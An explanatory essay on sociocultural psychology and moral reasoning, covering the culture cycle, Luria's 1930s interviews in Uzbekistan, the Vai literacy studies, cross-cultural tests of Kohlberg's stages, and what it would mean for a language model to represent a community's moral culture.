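# Sociocultural psychology and how culture shapes moral reasoning and the self

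## What sociocultural psychology claims about mind and morality

Sociocultural psychology studies how people become persons who think, feel and judge by taking part in the life of a community, and how their participation maintains or changes that community. It is a branch of cultural psychology, which joins psychology to anthropology. In *Sociocultural Psychology on the Move*, their introduction to a handbook of the subject, Rosa and Valsiner say it focuses on the normative side of culture, the background expectations that give actions meaning. Morality is therefore close to its main concern. A child who learns where to sleep, when to eat, how to behave in a classroom or how to tell a story also learns, mostly without being told, what is proper and whose business it is. Psychologists call these recurring, socially organised ways of doing things practices. A community's moral culture consists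 of the moral concepts and priorities that its practices sustain, its ways of justifying acts, and its internal disagreements.

### The claim and two weaker ones

The central claim is that mind and culture form each other. Shweder and Sullivan (1993), in *Cultural Psychology*, define their field as the comparative study of how the two "make each other up", and Kirschner and Martin, in *The Sociocultural Turn in Psychology*, call approaches of this kind "constitutive". Markus and Kitayama (2010), in *Cultures and Selves*, apply the claim to the self. A person's attention, emotions and motives take shape as brain and body become attuned to particular surroundings, and the person's actions reinforce, and sometimes change, the ideas and institutions in those surroundings. Barbara Rogoff, a developmental psychologist who has worked for some fifty years in a Mayan town in Guatemala, sees learning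 as a change in how a child takes part in what the community is doing, rather than as taking in pieces of information from outside. What the community does also shifts a little in the process.

A much weaker claim is that people in all cultures think in the same way but start from different beliefs. Shweder (2011) recounts an example in *The Three Psychologies*. The psychologists Michael Cole and John Gay had run cognitive experiments with the Kpelle people of Liberia and reported differences in thought processes. An anthropologist replied that the Kpelle had the same thought processes as anyone else and performed differently on the tests only because their beliefs, values and classifications differed. Shweder grants that most cultural psychologists study beliefs, values and classifications. But he would resist the claim that only these differ, because what people think about can decide how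 they think, so content and process may not be as separate as the anthropologist supposed. Moral verdicts should converge once people agree on the facts of a case if they reason alike from different beliefs, but can still differ if practices have shaped what each person counts as a reason.

Another weaker claim is that culture is one more variable, an outside force acting on a mind whose workings are already fixed. In *Culture in Development*, Cole finds this view in the classic theories of child development. Arnold Gesell attributed development mainly to biological maturation, B. F. Skinner to the environment, and Jean Piaget to the interaction of the two. When such theories include culture, they tend to present it as separate from the child. Gesell compared it to a glove that takes its shape from the hand. Cole argues instead that culture is the medium in which biology and environment interact,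 a stock of words, tools and routines left by earlier generations.

These claims are compatible with babies being born with many abilities. Shweder and Sullivan draw on Janet Werker's research into what infants can hear. Babies at first detect differences between speech sounds that their own parents miss, such as the two "t" sounds of Hindi, one with a puff of breath and one without. Most babies in English-speaking homes lose this ability by about their first birthday, but an American child who spends the first eighteen months of life in India, and speaks a few words of Hindi there, can keep it into adulthood. So children keep some of the abilities they are born with and lose others, depending on the culture they take part in. The analogy helps explain how culture could shape moral concepts, but it gives less support for the claim that it does, because moral concepts may not behave like speech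 sounds.

### Two ancestries and a quarrel about method

The older tradition began in the Soviet Union in the 1920s with Lev Vygotsky, Alexander Luria and Aleksei Leontiev, who held that people think by means of signs and tools that they inherit. Greenfield (2000), in *Three approaches to the psychology of culture*, traces the later American tradition to Harvard's Department of Social Relations, which taught psychology, sociology and anthropology together and where she and Richard Shweder trained. With some reluctance, she also traces it to the Cold War. The Ford Foundation paid for Cole and Gay's work in Liberia at a time when American liberals hoped that development aid would keep poor countries from turning communist. The two traditions soon met when Cole and Sylvia Scribner helped edit Vygotsky's *Mind in Society* for English readers while mentoring the young Rogoff. Hazel Markus and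 Shinobu Kitayama came from social psychology, and in Greenfield's account their 1991 article on independent and interdependent selves finally got mainstream psychologists to pay attention.

Cultural psychologists define themselves against cross-cultural psychologists. As Greenfield describes it, the cross-cultural psychologist ideally takes a procedure with known statistical properties, such as an IQ test, and gives it in another society to compare the results, while the cultural psychologist ideally builds the procedure out of local life. When Greenfield studied how people in a Maya community learn to represent patterns, she made the task out of woven patterns they already knew. She meant it for that community alone, so any comparison with other places had to come second. Cross-cultural psychologists also typically use a label such as "Maya" as the independent variable, whereas cultural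 psychologists try to observe the conversations, teaching and daily routines that the label stands for.

As a graduate student, Rogoff gave memory tests to Mayan children and came to think that their scores mainly reflected how familiar they were with the peculiar social situation of a test. If she had simply compared those scores with American ones, the children would have seemed to have poor memories. In later work, she and her colleagues found that people recalled more when remembering served a purpose that made sense to them.

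Without a common procedure, the local approach makes it hard to say how much two communities differ, or to rule out rival explanations of the difference. When Rogoff applied for grants, one funder's reviewers wanted her to control for more variables to isolate the effect of culture, and another's asked why she was using such outdated methods. She told the first that controlling for variables destroys the holistic idea of culture. Her answer follows from the theory, but it leaves a sceptic with little to check. In practice, the boundary between cultural and cross-cultural psychology is looser than either camp's ideal. Greenfield says that she oversimplifies it for the sake of exposition, and Cole notes that some researchers regard cross-cultural comparison as one of the methods available to cultural psychologists.

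### The culture cycle

Markus and her colleagues describe how mind and culture shape each other as a "culture cycle" with four layers: ideas, institutions, interactions and individuals. *Understanding Culture Clashes and Catalyzing Change* (Hamedani and Markus, 2019) illustrates the cycle with an ordinary American practice, going to college.

The ideas are the shared, often invisible beliefs about what is good, right, natural or real. At elite colleges, one such belief is that a smart student is independent and innately clever. Institutions turn ideas into rules and incentives, here through the college's curriculum, faculty hiring and policies. A student who finds nobody of her own background on the reading list or among the faculty gets few signs that scholarship is for people like her. The interactions are the daily encounters in classrooms and dormitories, along with the stories, advertisements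 and devices that make some ways of behaving easier than others. Individuals come last in this direction, with their feelings, judgements and sense of who they are. A student from a working-class family may see her degree as something she achieves for her parents. In a setting that prizes finding one's own path, she may begin to doubt that she belongs, while a classmate who grew up with the same ideas as the college may not notice that it has a culture.

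Individuals also shape the culture in this cycle. The same student might look for a mentor who shares her background, or talk in a seminar about what she owes her family. If enough students press for it, the college may add courses in which groups discuss their differences, or change whom it hires, and in time its idea of an educated person may expand to include someone who studies for the sake of others. If she instead adapts by learning to speak of her own goals, and does well, she still shapes the culture by reproducing it, because the next intake has one more example of the independent student to follow.

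Hamedani and Markus give no layer priority, and they expect a change in one to stall when the others work against it. For example, students tend to find a college insincere if it says it values diversity but doesn't change its policies. The cycle is weak as a theory because almost any outcome fits it if every layer can affect every other and individuals may reinforce, resist or change what they find. Hamedani and Markus call it a tool, which seems right, since it helps researchers decide where to look but predicts little by itself.

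Sociocultural psychologists also apply the word "culture" to social classes, religions, regions and professions as readily as to nations. Critics are wary of such labels for groups of any size. The psychologists Elliot Turiel and Per Gjerde have objected that research on the traits of "a culture" ends up stereotyping people. Gjerde points out that people often comply with customs whose rationale they reject, and that some oppose them openly. In theory, the cycle allows for dissenters, but a study that reports only a group's average does not show them.

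### Universal reasoning, variation and relativism

The main rival is a universalist position, which holds that moral understanding develops from reasoning about harm, fairness and rights that all children can do. Children everywhere get hurt and hurt others, lose things to stronger children, and argue over shares, and from this they can work out for themselves that hitting is wrong because of what it does to the victim, whether or not an adult has forbidden it. Lawrence Kohlberg described this development as a sequence of stages, and Turiel argued that children distinguish moral rules from conventions early on. In *Cultural Psychology*, a guide to his own research, Haidt sums up the debate between Turiel and Shweder as one over whether morality really varies by culture. This summary is a little blunt, because universalists accept a good deal of variation, which they attribute to local conventions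 and differing beliefs about the facts. If people believe that the dead suffer when their graves go untended, then they see neglecting a grave as harmful, and they are still reasoning about harm when they condemn it. The two positions disagree about cases where people agree that nobody suffers but still condemn an act, for example as a breach of duty or a defilement.

For a long time psychologists had little evidence to settle such a question, because they mostly studied people like their own students. In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan called these populations WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and argued that their results are often unusual by world standards. Jeffrey Arnett had found that 96 per cent of participants in papers from leading psychology journals came from Western industrialised countries, which hold about 12 per cent of the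 world's people, and 68 per cent came from the United States alone. A finding from such a sample may hold everywhere, but psychologists cannot tell from the sample whether it does. Greenfield goes further, describing classical social and developmental psychology as one local psychology among others.

Even if moral judgements vary deeply between communities, moral relativism does not follow. Relativism is the thesis that only the standards of some community make a moral judgement true or justified. Inferring it from differences in what people judge to be right requires a further premise, that no consideration from outside a community could ever count against its standards, and no survey can establish that premise. People have disagreed about the shape of the earth, though it has only one shape. Worldwide agreement would not prove a judgement correct either, since everyone might share the same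 mistake.

Leading cultural psychologists do not claim to be relativists of this sort. Shweder calls it reckless to describe the field as radical relativism, and he and Sullivan use the slogan "universalism without the uniformity" to mean that human beings share a large and varied stock of mental capacities, from which each culture develops some and neglects others. They add that a difference between groups need not be a deficiency in one of them. This claim depends on a view of what a good life or a sound mind may look like, so it needs its own argument, as would the claim that the difference is a deficiency.

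### What it would mean for a language model to represent a moral culture

Researchers now give the questionnaires and dilemmas of moral psychology to language models as well as to people. A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, given any stretch of text. Developers first train it on a huge amount of writing, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to whatever actually came next. A model that predicts well has learned regularities in how people write, including how they praise, blame and make excuses. Communities that publish more have more influence on what it learns. Developers then train the model further to answer requests. People write sample answers, people or other models rank competing ones, and the developer adjusts the model towards the higher-ranked answers. This stage introduces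 the preferences of the company and its raters.

The remaining influence is the prompt, the text that the model receives when someone uses it. A prompt doesn't change the model's internal numbers, but it can change the answers considerably. Cultural prompting uses this effect by instructing the model to answer as a member of a named country or community. Models usually pick among the probable words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and a researcher learns little from asking only once.

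A model trained in this way has processed a community's writing but has never taken part in its meals, schooling or funerals. Shweder and Sullivan distinguish the concepts people use when they act from the doctrines they can state, much as speakers follow a grammar that few of them could write down. A model may still pick up some of these concepts from text, because people reveal more than they state when they write letters, novels and complaints.

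Whether a model can represent a moral culture also depends on what "representing" means, and it may mean three different things. For example, a model might be asked whether a grown son may refuse to support his ageing father. It could describe the community's views, accurately stating what members believe about a son's duty and where they disagree. It could predict how members' answers are distributed. If 70 per cent would condemn the son, 20 per cent would excuse him and the rest are unsure, a good prediction reproduces those shares, while a model that always condemns him matches the majority but gets the distribution wrong. Or it could reason from the community's premises. In a case that no survey covers, such as a father who deserted the family and returns in need forty years later, it would have to reach a verdict through considerations that members recognise as their own, giving each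 roughly the weight they would.

People and their instruments can also have one of these abilities without the others. A pollster's formula may predict answers from age, religion and schooling without revealing anyone's reasons. A woman who has lived in one village all her life may reason easily from its premises but badly misjudge how many of her neighbours agree with her. Researchers can test predictions against survey data and use ethnography to correct descriptions. Reasoning is the hardest of the three to score because members of the community have to judge the arguments, and they will not all agree.

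## Luria's interviews in Soviet Central Asia

In 1931 and 1932 Alexander Luria led two expeditions to remote villages in Uzbekistan and to the mountains of neighbouring Kirghizia. He wanted to know whether going to school, or helping to run a collective farm, changes how people reason and how they see themselves. Lev Vygotsky planned the work with him but was too ill with tuberculosis to travel. Luria based most of his hypotheses on Vygotsky's theory.

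### Vygotsky's theory

Vygotsky began with the problem of how to study complex mental functions such as deliberate remembering and deductive reasoning. The introduction to his *Mind in Society* recounts that Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, believed that psychologists could never study these functions through experiments. Physiologists like Ivan Pavlov could explain simple reflexes but had no good way to extend their explanations to complex functions.

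Vygotsky's solution was the idea of mediation, which Cole (1976) explains in his *Foreword* to the English edition of Luria's findings. In a reflex, a stimulus leads directly to a response, but people can also put something they have made between the two. Someone ties a knot in a rope to record a debt, and months later he sees the knot and remembers the debt. By changing his surroundings, he has influenced his own later behavior. The knot is a sign, which works on the mind much as a tool works on the world. Words are the signs people use most. Luria (1974), in *Cognitive Development*, gives the example of *chasy*, the Russian word for a watch. It is built on the word for an hour, so a child who learns the name also learns that a watch has to do with time.

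Children get most of their signs from other people. Vygotsky therefore held that every higher mental function appears twice in a child's development, first between people and then within the child. He called this shift internalisation. One of his examples is pointing. A baby reaches for something too far away, and the mother takes the reach as a request and hands over the object. In time the baby makes the movement to signal to her, and the reach becomes a gesture. Similarly, a child whose father keeps asking where she last had her shoes may later ask herself the same question.

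A test of what children can do alone misses what they can so far do only with help. Vygotsky described two ten-year-olds who, on their own, both solve problems at the level of an average eight-year-old. With hints, one solves problems meant for twelve-year-olds, while the other solves only those meant for nine-year-olds. He called the distance between unaided and aided performance the zone of proximal development. He argued that good teaching works inside this zone, so that learning runs ahead of development.

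If thought depends on signs and shared activities, adults whose communities use different ones should think differently. Luria asked whether a change in social life gives people only new knowledge and habits or reorganises their mental processes. The anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers had already taken the first view, arguing that people everywhere follow the same logical laws and merely sort the world into different categories.

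### Riddles in the tea house

Luria, in *The Making of Mind*, lists five groups of people, none of whom had any higher education:

- illiterate women in remote villages, whom only female interviewers could visit;
- illiterate peasants in remote villages who still farmed on their own account;
- women on short courses for kindergarten teachers, mostly with no earlier schooling;
- collective farm activists, who chaired farms or led work brigades, and many of whom could barely read;
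- women at a teachers' school, admitted after two or three years of study.

He expected to find abstract thinking only in the last three.

Luria thought that strangers who arrived with tests would get misleading results, so his team started with long conversations in tea houses or around campfires, often with several villagers at once, and introduced the tasks as if they were riddles. After each answer, the interviewer asked for reasons or quoted an imaginary opponent who had answered differently. An assistant took notes unobtrusively. The interviewers also offered help with some problems to see how far people could use that help on the next problem. This applied Vygotsky's point about aided performance to adults.

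They began with perception. Illiterate village women named drawings of geometric figures after familiar objects, such as a plate, a tent or a bracelet, while the women at the teachers' school used only geometric names. When given skeins of coloured wool, village women, many of them excellent weavers, named the shades after mulberry leaves in summer or young peas. Many refused to group the skeins because each was different.

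In the grouping task, people saw drawings of four objects and had to say which did not belong. Rakmat, an illiterate peasant of thirty, saw a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet. The expected answer is the log, because the others are tools. Rakmat kept all four, because a saw and a hatchet are useless without wood. When told that another man had left out the log, he supposed the man had plenty of firewood. Rakmat saw the distinction, since he agreed that one word could not cover both wheels and pliers, but he thought it was irrelevant. Most illiterate villagers answered like him, and some called the abstract grouping stupid. People who had taken short courses mixed practical and abstract groupings. Those with only a year or two of school grouped by category immediately.

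### The white bears

Luria's best-known problem was a syllogism, an argument whose conclusion follows from two premises. The interviewer said that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya, a group of Arctic islands, is in that region, then asked what colour the bears there were. To deduce that they are white, listeners do not need to know anything about bears, but they must accept the first premise on the interviewer's word, treat it as having no exceptions, and connect it with the second.

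A 37-year-old villager replied that there were different sorts of bears. When the interviewer repeated the problem, he said he had seen a black bear but no others, and that each locality had its own animals. When the interviewer pressed him again, he said that people like him spoke only of what they had seen. He added that an old man who had seen a white bear could be believed, but that he himself could not say. A young Uzbek who was listening then said that, going by the interviewer's words, the bears must be white.

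Illiterate villagers refused almost every problem of this kind. They did better with familiar material. When told that cotton grows well where it is hot and dry, and that England is cold and damp, and asked whether cotton could grow there, some at first said they had never been to England. After a long discussion they agreed that "from your words" it could not. The educated groups drew the conclusion immediately, whether or not they knew anything about the subject.

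Luria concluded that the villagers reasoned very well about matters within their experience but had not learned to use syllogisms to reason beyond it. The transcript can also be read differently. The man argues that people should speak only of what they have seen or heard from a reliable witness, and that he cannot answer because he has done neither. This is a valid deduction from a general premise, and the premise is partly a moral one about what an honest person may claim to know. But this reading does not explain all the villagers' responses. When the interviewers asked illiterate villagers to repeat a syllogism about whether gold rusts, several turned it into a string of separate questions. They had not connected the premises, so they could hardly have been refusing on principle to draw a conclusion from them, and the form itself was probably unfamiliar.

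### What people said about their own character

The last interviews concerned the self, and Luria called them "anti-Cartesian experiments". René Descartes had treated a person's awareness of his own mind as the starting point of knowledge. Luria expected that people first learn to see the qualities of others, by working with them and judging what they do, and only afterwards see qualities in themselves.

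The interviewers asked people what sort of person they were, what their shortcomings were and whether they would like to be different. Many illiterate villagers answered by describing their circumstances. A man of thirty-eight from a mountain pasture camp said that he had arrived very poor and now had a wife and children, and that he would have liked more land to sow some wheat. When asked about his shortcomings, he said how much wheat he had sown that year and that the shortcomings were gradually being put right. The interviewer explained that some people are calm and others hot-tempered, and asked what he thought of himself. He replied that "we" behave well, because nobody would respect bad people. Another villager, who was thirty-six, asked how he could talk about his own character and told the interviewer to ask others.

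Collective farm activists more often described themselves in the way the interviewers had hoped. One called himself an average person, admitted to a bad temper and a poor memory, and said he needed more education. Activists also tended to measure themselves against what the farm expected of a good worker. Luria inferred that critical self-awareness comes at the end of a person's social development, and that the activists had gained it by taking part in collective life.

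Luria's evidence shows that the activists described their own characters more readily, but not that the villagers were less aware of theirs. The man who said "ask others" may have thought that other people can judge a person's character better than that person can, or that it is rude to praise oneself. Some villagers may have understood a different question. The Russian word for shortcomings, *nedostatki*, also means shortages. If the Uzbek wording had the same double meaning, a poor farmer who answered by talking about his wheat was giving a sensible answer.

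The activists had practised talking about their faults. Luria lists the "recognition and correction of shortcomings" among the new activities on collective farms, and a person who has sat through such meetings knows what a stranger wants to hear when he asks about faults. The interviews therefore support a connection between community life and the way people present themselves. But a villager might well regret losing his temper with his brother without ever having had reason to list "bad temper" as one of his traits. Later questionnaires on the independent and interdependent self also rely on what people say about themselves.

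### Politics and the ranking of peoples

Cole writes that Luria went looking for evidence of the intellectual benefits of the socialist order as well as support for the theory. The state was forcing peasants into collective farms and punishing those who resisted, although Luria's book describes people suddenly freed from oppression. Villagers had good reason to be careful with educated outsiders who asked about their land and their faults, even in a friendly conversation over tea. The man who was asked about the white bears seems to have had the difference between villagers and outsiders in mind when he remarked that "our tsar isn't like yours".

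Luria's theory also ranked people on a scale that came from Vygotsky's work on children, although Luria rejected the idea that some races are inferior and dismissed the old comparison of "primitive" adults with children as superficial and reactionary. On that scale, grouping things by their use in a practical situation was typical of older preschoolers and primary school pupils, and adolescents moved on to abstract categories. By placing Rakmat's answers on the same scale, Luria made the difference between a peasant and a student look like a difference in maturity. Soviet critics attacked the findings as an insult to the peoples of Central Asia, and the full account did not appear until 1974. The critics' motives were political, since the state wanted to hear that its citizens were already modern, but the objection to the scale is fair.

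Another weakness of the comparison between groups is that Luria spoke of changes in thinking but mostly compared different people at one time, instead of following the same people through school. Those who became activists or students may have been more confident or curious to begin with. They also differed from the villagers in several ways at once. According to *On One Expedition for the Study of Cognitive Processes*, the people with a year or two of primary school were also active in politics and had visited other places, including towns. Any of these experiences might have taught them to answer an odd question from a stranger, and Luria's design cannot separate their effects.

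Some later readers attributed the difference to writing. Walter Ong, a scholar of oral and literate cultures whom Yanase (2010) quotes at length, called Luria's problems "schoolroom questions". Ong thought them legitimate but said they came from a world that people without writing do not share. He held that formal logic and self-analysis derive from "text-formed thought". If he was right, literacy should produce the change wherever people acquire it, whether or not they attend school.

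### Literacy without school

In *Remembering Alexander Luria*, Michael Cole recalls going to Moscow at twenty-four, on a post-doctoral exchange, to work with Luria. In the 1970s he and Sylvia Scribner studied the Vai of Liberia, among whom they could separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling. The Vai have their own script, invented in the nineteenth century, in which each character stands for a syllable. Vai men usually learned it at home from a friend or relative, and used it to write letters and keep accounts. Some Vai also read Arabic, which they had learned in Qur'anic schools largely by memorising and reciting. Others had learned English in government schools, and many could not read at all.

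According to *Oral Vs. Literate Cultures*, Scribner and Cole hoped to find evidence that mastering a written language changes how people classify, reason and remember. They observed how the Vai used each script, interviewed several hundred adults, and tested their classification, memory and logic. They then compared people with different combinations of the three literacies, and statistically controlled for other differences in background.

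Men who read only Vai did not do better across the board than men who could not read, as they should have if writing itself transformed the mind. People who had been to English-language schools did better on syllogisms, and schooling made the most consistent difference to how well people explained their answers, which pupils practise every day with teachers who already know the answers.

Scribner and Cole then designed tests around what each group of readers did. Vai letter-writers, who have to make themselves clear to someone who is not there, were better at explaining a board game to a listener who could not see it. The Vai script leaves no spaces between words, so its readers are used to assembling words from syllables, and they were better at understanding sentences spoken one syllable at a time. People who had studied the Qur'an were better at recalling a list that grew by one word each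 round, which resembles how pupils build up a passage by heart. They had no advantage when they could recall the words in any order.

These results led Scribner and Cole to link particular practices to particular skills, rather than broad forms of social life to general levels of thinking, as Luria had. They treated literacy as a family of practices, each with its own purposes, materials and knowledge. In his *Foreword*, Cole rereads Luria's data along similar lines. He is inclined to think that people were applying modes of thought they already had to the peculiar situation of the experiment, not acquiring new ones as Luria believed. The cotton problem supports this reading, because villagers drew the conclusion once they understood that they were to go by the interviewer's words. Scribner similarly found, when she compared studies of syllogisms from Liberia and Mexico, that people without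 schooling who justified an answer by the premises nearly always got it right.

The Vai study counts heavily against Ong's explanation of the interviews, because men who had read and written for years without going to school still handled the schoolroom questions much as their illiterate neighbours did. Literacy might have wider effects where it has more uses, since Vai readers had letters and account books but no newspapers or libraries in their script. Scribner and Cole also did not decide who went to school, so the schooled Vai may have differed from their neighbours in ways that statistical adjustment missed.

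## Kohlberg's stages tested across cultures

Luria placed peasants and students on a single scale of intellectual maturity. Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, built a similar scale for moral reasoning. For his doctoral research, finished in 1958, he interviewed 72 Chicago boys about hypothetical moral problems. The boys were aged 10, 13 and 16 and came from middle- and lower-class families. He sorted their reasons into six stages and came to believe that people everywhere pass through these in the same order. Psychologists have since used his interview in dozens of countries.

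### The Heinz dilemma and its scoring

In the best-known problem, a woman is dying of cancer and a druggist in her town has discovered a form of radium that might save her. He pays $200 for the radium and charges $2,000 for a small dose. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only about half the price. The druggist refuses to lower the price or wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. The interviewer asks whether Heinz should have done that, and why.

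A respondent's stage depends on their reasons, not their verdict. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) includes two typical answers that condemn the theft. A young child says that stealing is against the law and, when asked to elaborate, can add only "because you'll get punished". An older respondent says that if everybody set up their own beliefs about right and wrong, "you would have chaos", and that civilisation needs a legal structure that people have to follow. The first answer is scored at stage 1 because the child treats rules as commands backed by punishment, and the second at stage 4 because the speaker explains what laws do for society as a whole. A child who approved of the theft because Heinz won't get punished would also be giving a stage 1 answer.

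Interviewers ask follow-up questions about the Heinz dilemma, such as whether Heinz violated the druggist's rights and what sentence a judge should give him, and then go on to other dilemmas. Scorers compare each argument with the criteria in a manual. Kohlberg found that scorers working independently mostly agreed.

| Level | Stage | What makes an act right | A typical argument about Heinz |
|---|---|---|---|
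| Preconventional | 1 | Obeying authority and avoiding punishment | Stealing is bad because you go to jail. |
| | 2 | Serving one's own interests and making fair deals | His wife might return the favour some day. |
| Conventional | 3 | Having good motives and meeting the expectations of people close to one | No husband should sit and watch his wife die. |
| | 4 | Keeping the law and doing one's duty so that society holds together | If everyone with a good motive stole, society would break down. |
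| Postconventional | 5 | Protecting basic rights and changing unfair laws by agreement | Her right to live comes before his property, and a stranger's would too. |
| | 6 | Following principles of justice that treat everyone's claims impartially | The druggist would agree if he might turn out to be the wife. |

Kohlberg later stopped scoring stage 6 because he and other researchers had found nobody who reasoned that way consistently and the dilemmas did not distinguish it well from stage 5.

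### One order for everyone

Kohlberg claimed that the sequence is invariant, meaning that many people stop early but nobody skips a stage or goes back. He thought that people advance by facing objections to their reasoning, and that the order is neither genetic nor taught by adults. Suppose a man says that everyone must obey the law because society depends on it, and a woman replies that Nazi Germany was well organised. He now needs a standard for judging a society's laws, and looking for one may move him towards stage 5.

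Kohlberg accepted that cultures teach different beliefs. One community may tell its children never to fight, and another may tell them to answer every insult. He argued that young children in both will at first reason about punishment. Years later, some in the first community will say that constant fighting leads to anarchy, and some in the second will say that society falls apart if nobody defends his honour. They disagree about fighting, but both groups now reason about social order, which is stage 4.

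To test whether people move through the stages in order, researchers have to follow the same people for years. In the first two studies that did so, some teenagers slipped back and others seemed to have skipped a stage. Kohlberg then rewrote the stage definitions and the scoring manual, using interviews with seven boys from his original sample. He tried the new manual on 51 others, whom his team had interviewed every three or four years over two decades. None skipped a stage, and about 6 per cent showed signs of regressing. Changing the measure after bad results invites suspicion, but Kohlberg at least tested the new version on different boys. He had also made the upper stages harder to reach. Under the new rules, stage 4 became dominant only when the boys were in their twenties and thirties, and stage 5 never became common.

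### What the reviews found

John Snarey's 1985 review covered 45 studies from 27 countries. He found preconventional and conventional reasoning in every culture, according to *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin, 2021). The order of the stages held up well where researchers had adapted the dilemmas carefully and interviewed people in their own language. But postconventional reasoning was absent from all eight tribal or village communities that Snarey classed as folk societies, according to *Culture and the quest for universal principles in moral reasoning* (Sachdeva, Singh and Medin, 2011). Snarey concluded that the theory was culturally biased because Kohlberg had developed it largely with city people.

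Stage 5 is rare even among Americans, so one village sample without it would mean little, but eight such samples are harder to attribute to chance. Harkness, Edwards and Super (1981) had already noticed the same gap in research from Kenya, Turkey, the Bahamas, British Honduras, Nigeria and India. In those studies, traditional adults in small face-to-face communities did not reason at stages 5 or 6, or mainly at stage 4.

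In 2007 John Gibbs, Snarey and two colleagues reviewed 75 studies from 23 countries. According to Jia and Krettenauer (2017), in *Recognizing Moral Identity as a Cultural Construct*, Gibbs's team concluded that the first four stages may be universal. Snarey had also worked on an earlier review, so the two are not fully independent. Gibbs had argued since the 1970s that only these four are true stages of development.

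A small Kenyan study gives some support to the middle of Kohlberg's scale. Harkness and colleagues interviewed twelve men in Kokwet, a Kipsigis village. Six were known locally for their honesty, and neighbours often asked them to help settle disputes. The other six, a comparison group, were about as wealthy and educated but had no such reputation. In one dilemma, a father promises his son that the boy can buy a record player with money he earns, then asks for the money to repair his own radio. Edwards (1985) prints all twelve answers in *Rationality, Culture, and the Construction of “Ethical Discourse”*. Most of the comparison group said briefly that the father should keep his promise. The men known for their honesty said more about trust between father and son. One of them argued that a father with money of his own had no right to make such a demand on a boy who had never wasted any. Another,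 aged 75, defended the request as a way to find out whether the boy's heart was "straight".

The leaders reasoned more at stage 3 and the other men more at stage 2. Schooling does not explain the difference, because four of the six leaders had never been to school. A study of 22 men in Papua New Guinea found a similar pattern. The samples are tiny, and men who often settle quarrels have practice in talking about them, much as Luria's activists had in talking about their faults. Still, the villagers chose these leaders independently of Kohlberg's scoring, and the scores agreed with their choice.

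### Answers that did not fit the manual

Snarey also collected complete answers that did not match the manual's definitions, and scorers could not decide between stages 3 and 4 or between 4 and 5. Members of Israeli kibbutzim, for example, argued from communal values, and scorers first guessed that these arguments were stage 4. Snarey, Kohlberg and a colleague later decided that some were full stage 5 arguments. They could correct this scoring error without changing the theory.

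Rescoring alone cannot account for the answers of Indian respondents in a 1983 study, who appealed to the unity of human, plant and animal life. Kohlberg had not discussed this idea, so his theory lacks a moral principle that people use. The form of the argument fits stage 5, because someone who thinks that all life is one, whatever the law or her neighbours say, is judging society by a standard that does not depend on it. Kohlberg's followers could add the principle to the scoring manual, but they would also have to rethink stage 6, which Kohlberg defined by the equal rights and dignity of human beings as individuals.

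In Ladakh, a culturally Tibetan region of northern India, Uwe Gielen and a colleague found that Buddhist monks scored lower than laypeople, and concluded that Kohlberg's theory could not account for principles of cooperation and nonviolence. But the low scores are plausible, since years of studying religious doctrine need not make anyone better at weighing competing claims, and monks may see fewer conflicts between strangers than traders do.

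But research in Nepal suggests that monks may understand the problem differently. In *Moral Reasoning among Tibetan Monks*, Heubner and Garrod (1993) gave Kohlberg's dilemmas to young monks at a Tibetan Buddhist monastery. None of them reached the postconventional level, according to In-Mind's article *Same Same?*. McGraw Hill's teaching text *Moral Reasoning* describes a monk who compared the suffering of one lifetime, if the wife died, with suffering over many lifetimes. A scorer who doesn't know about rebirth would hear a warning that Heinz will suffer for stealing as a small child's fear of punishment. The monk regards it as part of an account of how actions cause suffering, and in his tradition he should also prevent as much suffering as he can.

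If the monks in Ladakh thought in this way, their scores mainly reflect a different understanding of the task, although the manual may also undervalue nonviolence as a principle. A universalist could reply that the monks only hold a different belief about the facts and reason from it as anyone would. That may be right, but then a scorer cannot assign a stage without knowing the belief, and she cannot assume that all Buddhists share it. According to a summary on the website Peaceful Societies, the anthropologist Fernanda Pirie found that Buddhist villagers in Ladakh did not see morality in cosmological terms. This might help explain why laypeople's answers fitted the manual better.

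In a Taiwanese study from 1984, respondents' scores could change depending on whether they reasoned as a son or as a father. This is another problem for Kohlberg's theory, which predicts that people reason at much the same stage across dilemmas. His own subjects kept to their main stage only about two-thirds of the time, but the theory doesn't account for variation that depends on a person's role. If sons and fathers owe each other different things, a respondent can't say what "he" should do until she knows which one he is. She may be applying one general rule, that people should do what their position requires, and giving different reasons because the positions differ. So the task probably meant something different to her than it did to Kohlberg. If the manual scores a son's duties lower than a father's, the scoring is also at fault, because her thinking is equally complex in both roles.

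Researchers can ask about such duties directly. In the 1970s Benjamin Lee wrote dilemmas for Taiwan about what a good son owes his parents. In one, a son must decide whether to testify in court against his father, a communist spy. Edwards reports that people of different ages and levels of education discussed these dilemmas thoughtfully. Kohlberg came to accept that his own dilemmas neglected special obligations to family and friends. Carol Gilligan had persuaded him with a similar criticism, that a scale built around justice undervalued the reasons based on care that many American women gave.

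### Schooling, courts and the top of the scale

The universalists can answer many of these objections. Researchers have easily recognised stages 1 and 2 in every sample, and none of the three Asian findings shows people going through the stages in a different order. In *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, Boyes and Walker (1988) concluded that the strict criteria for a sequence of stages hold universally, although they doubted that the theory applies equally well everywhere. Edwards adds that Kohlberg's group derived the manual from interviews, so researchers can extend it with interviews from elsewhere, and the kibbutz case shows that this can work. But if researchers change the manual every time an answer fails to fit, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

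Kohlberg also argued that the upper stages were missing among villagers because they face different problems from city people, not because they are less able. In his account, norms of care and good faith work well in a village where everyone knows everyone else, so people have little reason to look beyond stage 3. A young woman who moves to the city finds that these norms have little influence on strangers and begins to see why people want laws and courts. If she goes to university, her teachers may question the assumptions she grew up with.

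The explanation is plausible, but it weakens the theory considerably because it makes the upper stages look like the skills Scribner and Cole found among the Vai, which people develop through particular practices. Gibbs described stages 5 and 6 as reflections on morality that depend more on education and culture than on cognitive maturity, and Kohlberg came to agree about development beyond stage 5. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues replace stages with looser patterns of thought and say that theories like Kohlberg's are most useful for "macromorality", the formal institutions, rules and roles of a society. They distinguish this from people's everyday dealings with one another, where the leaders of Kokwet did much of their moral work.

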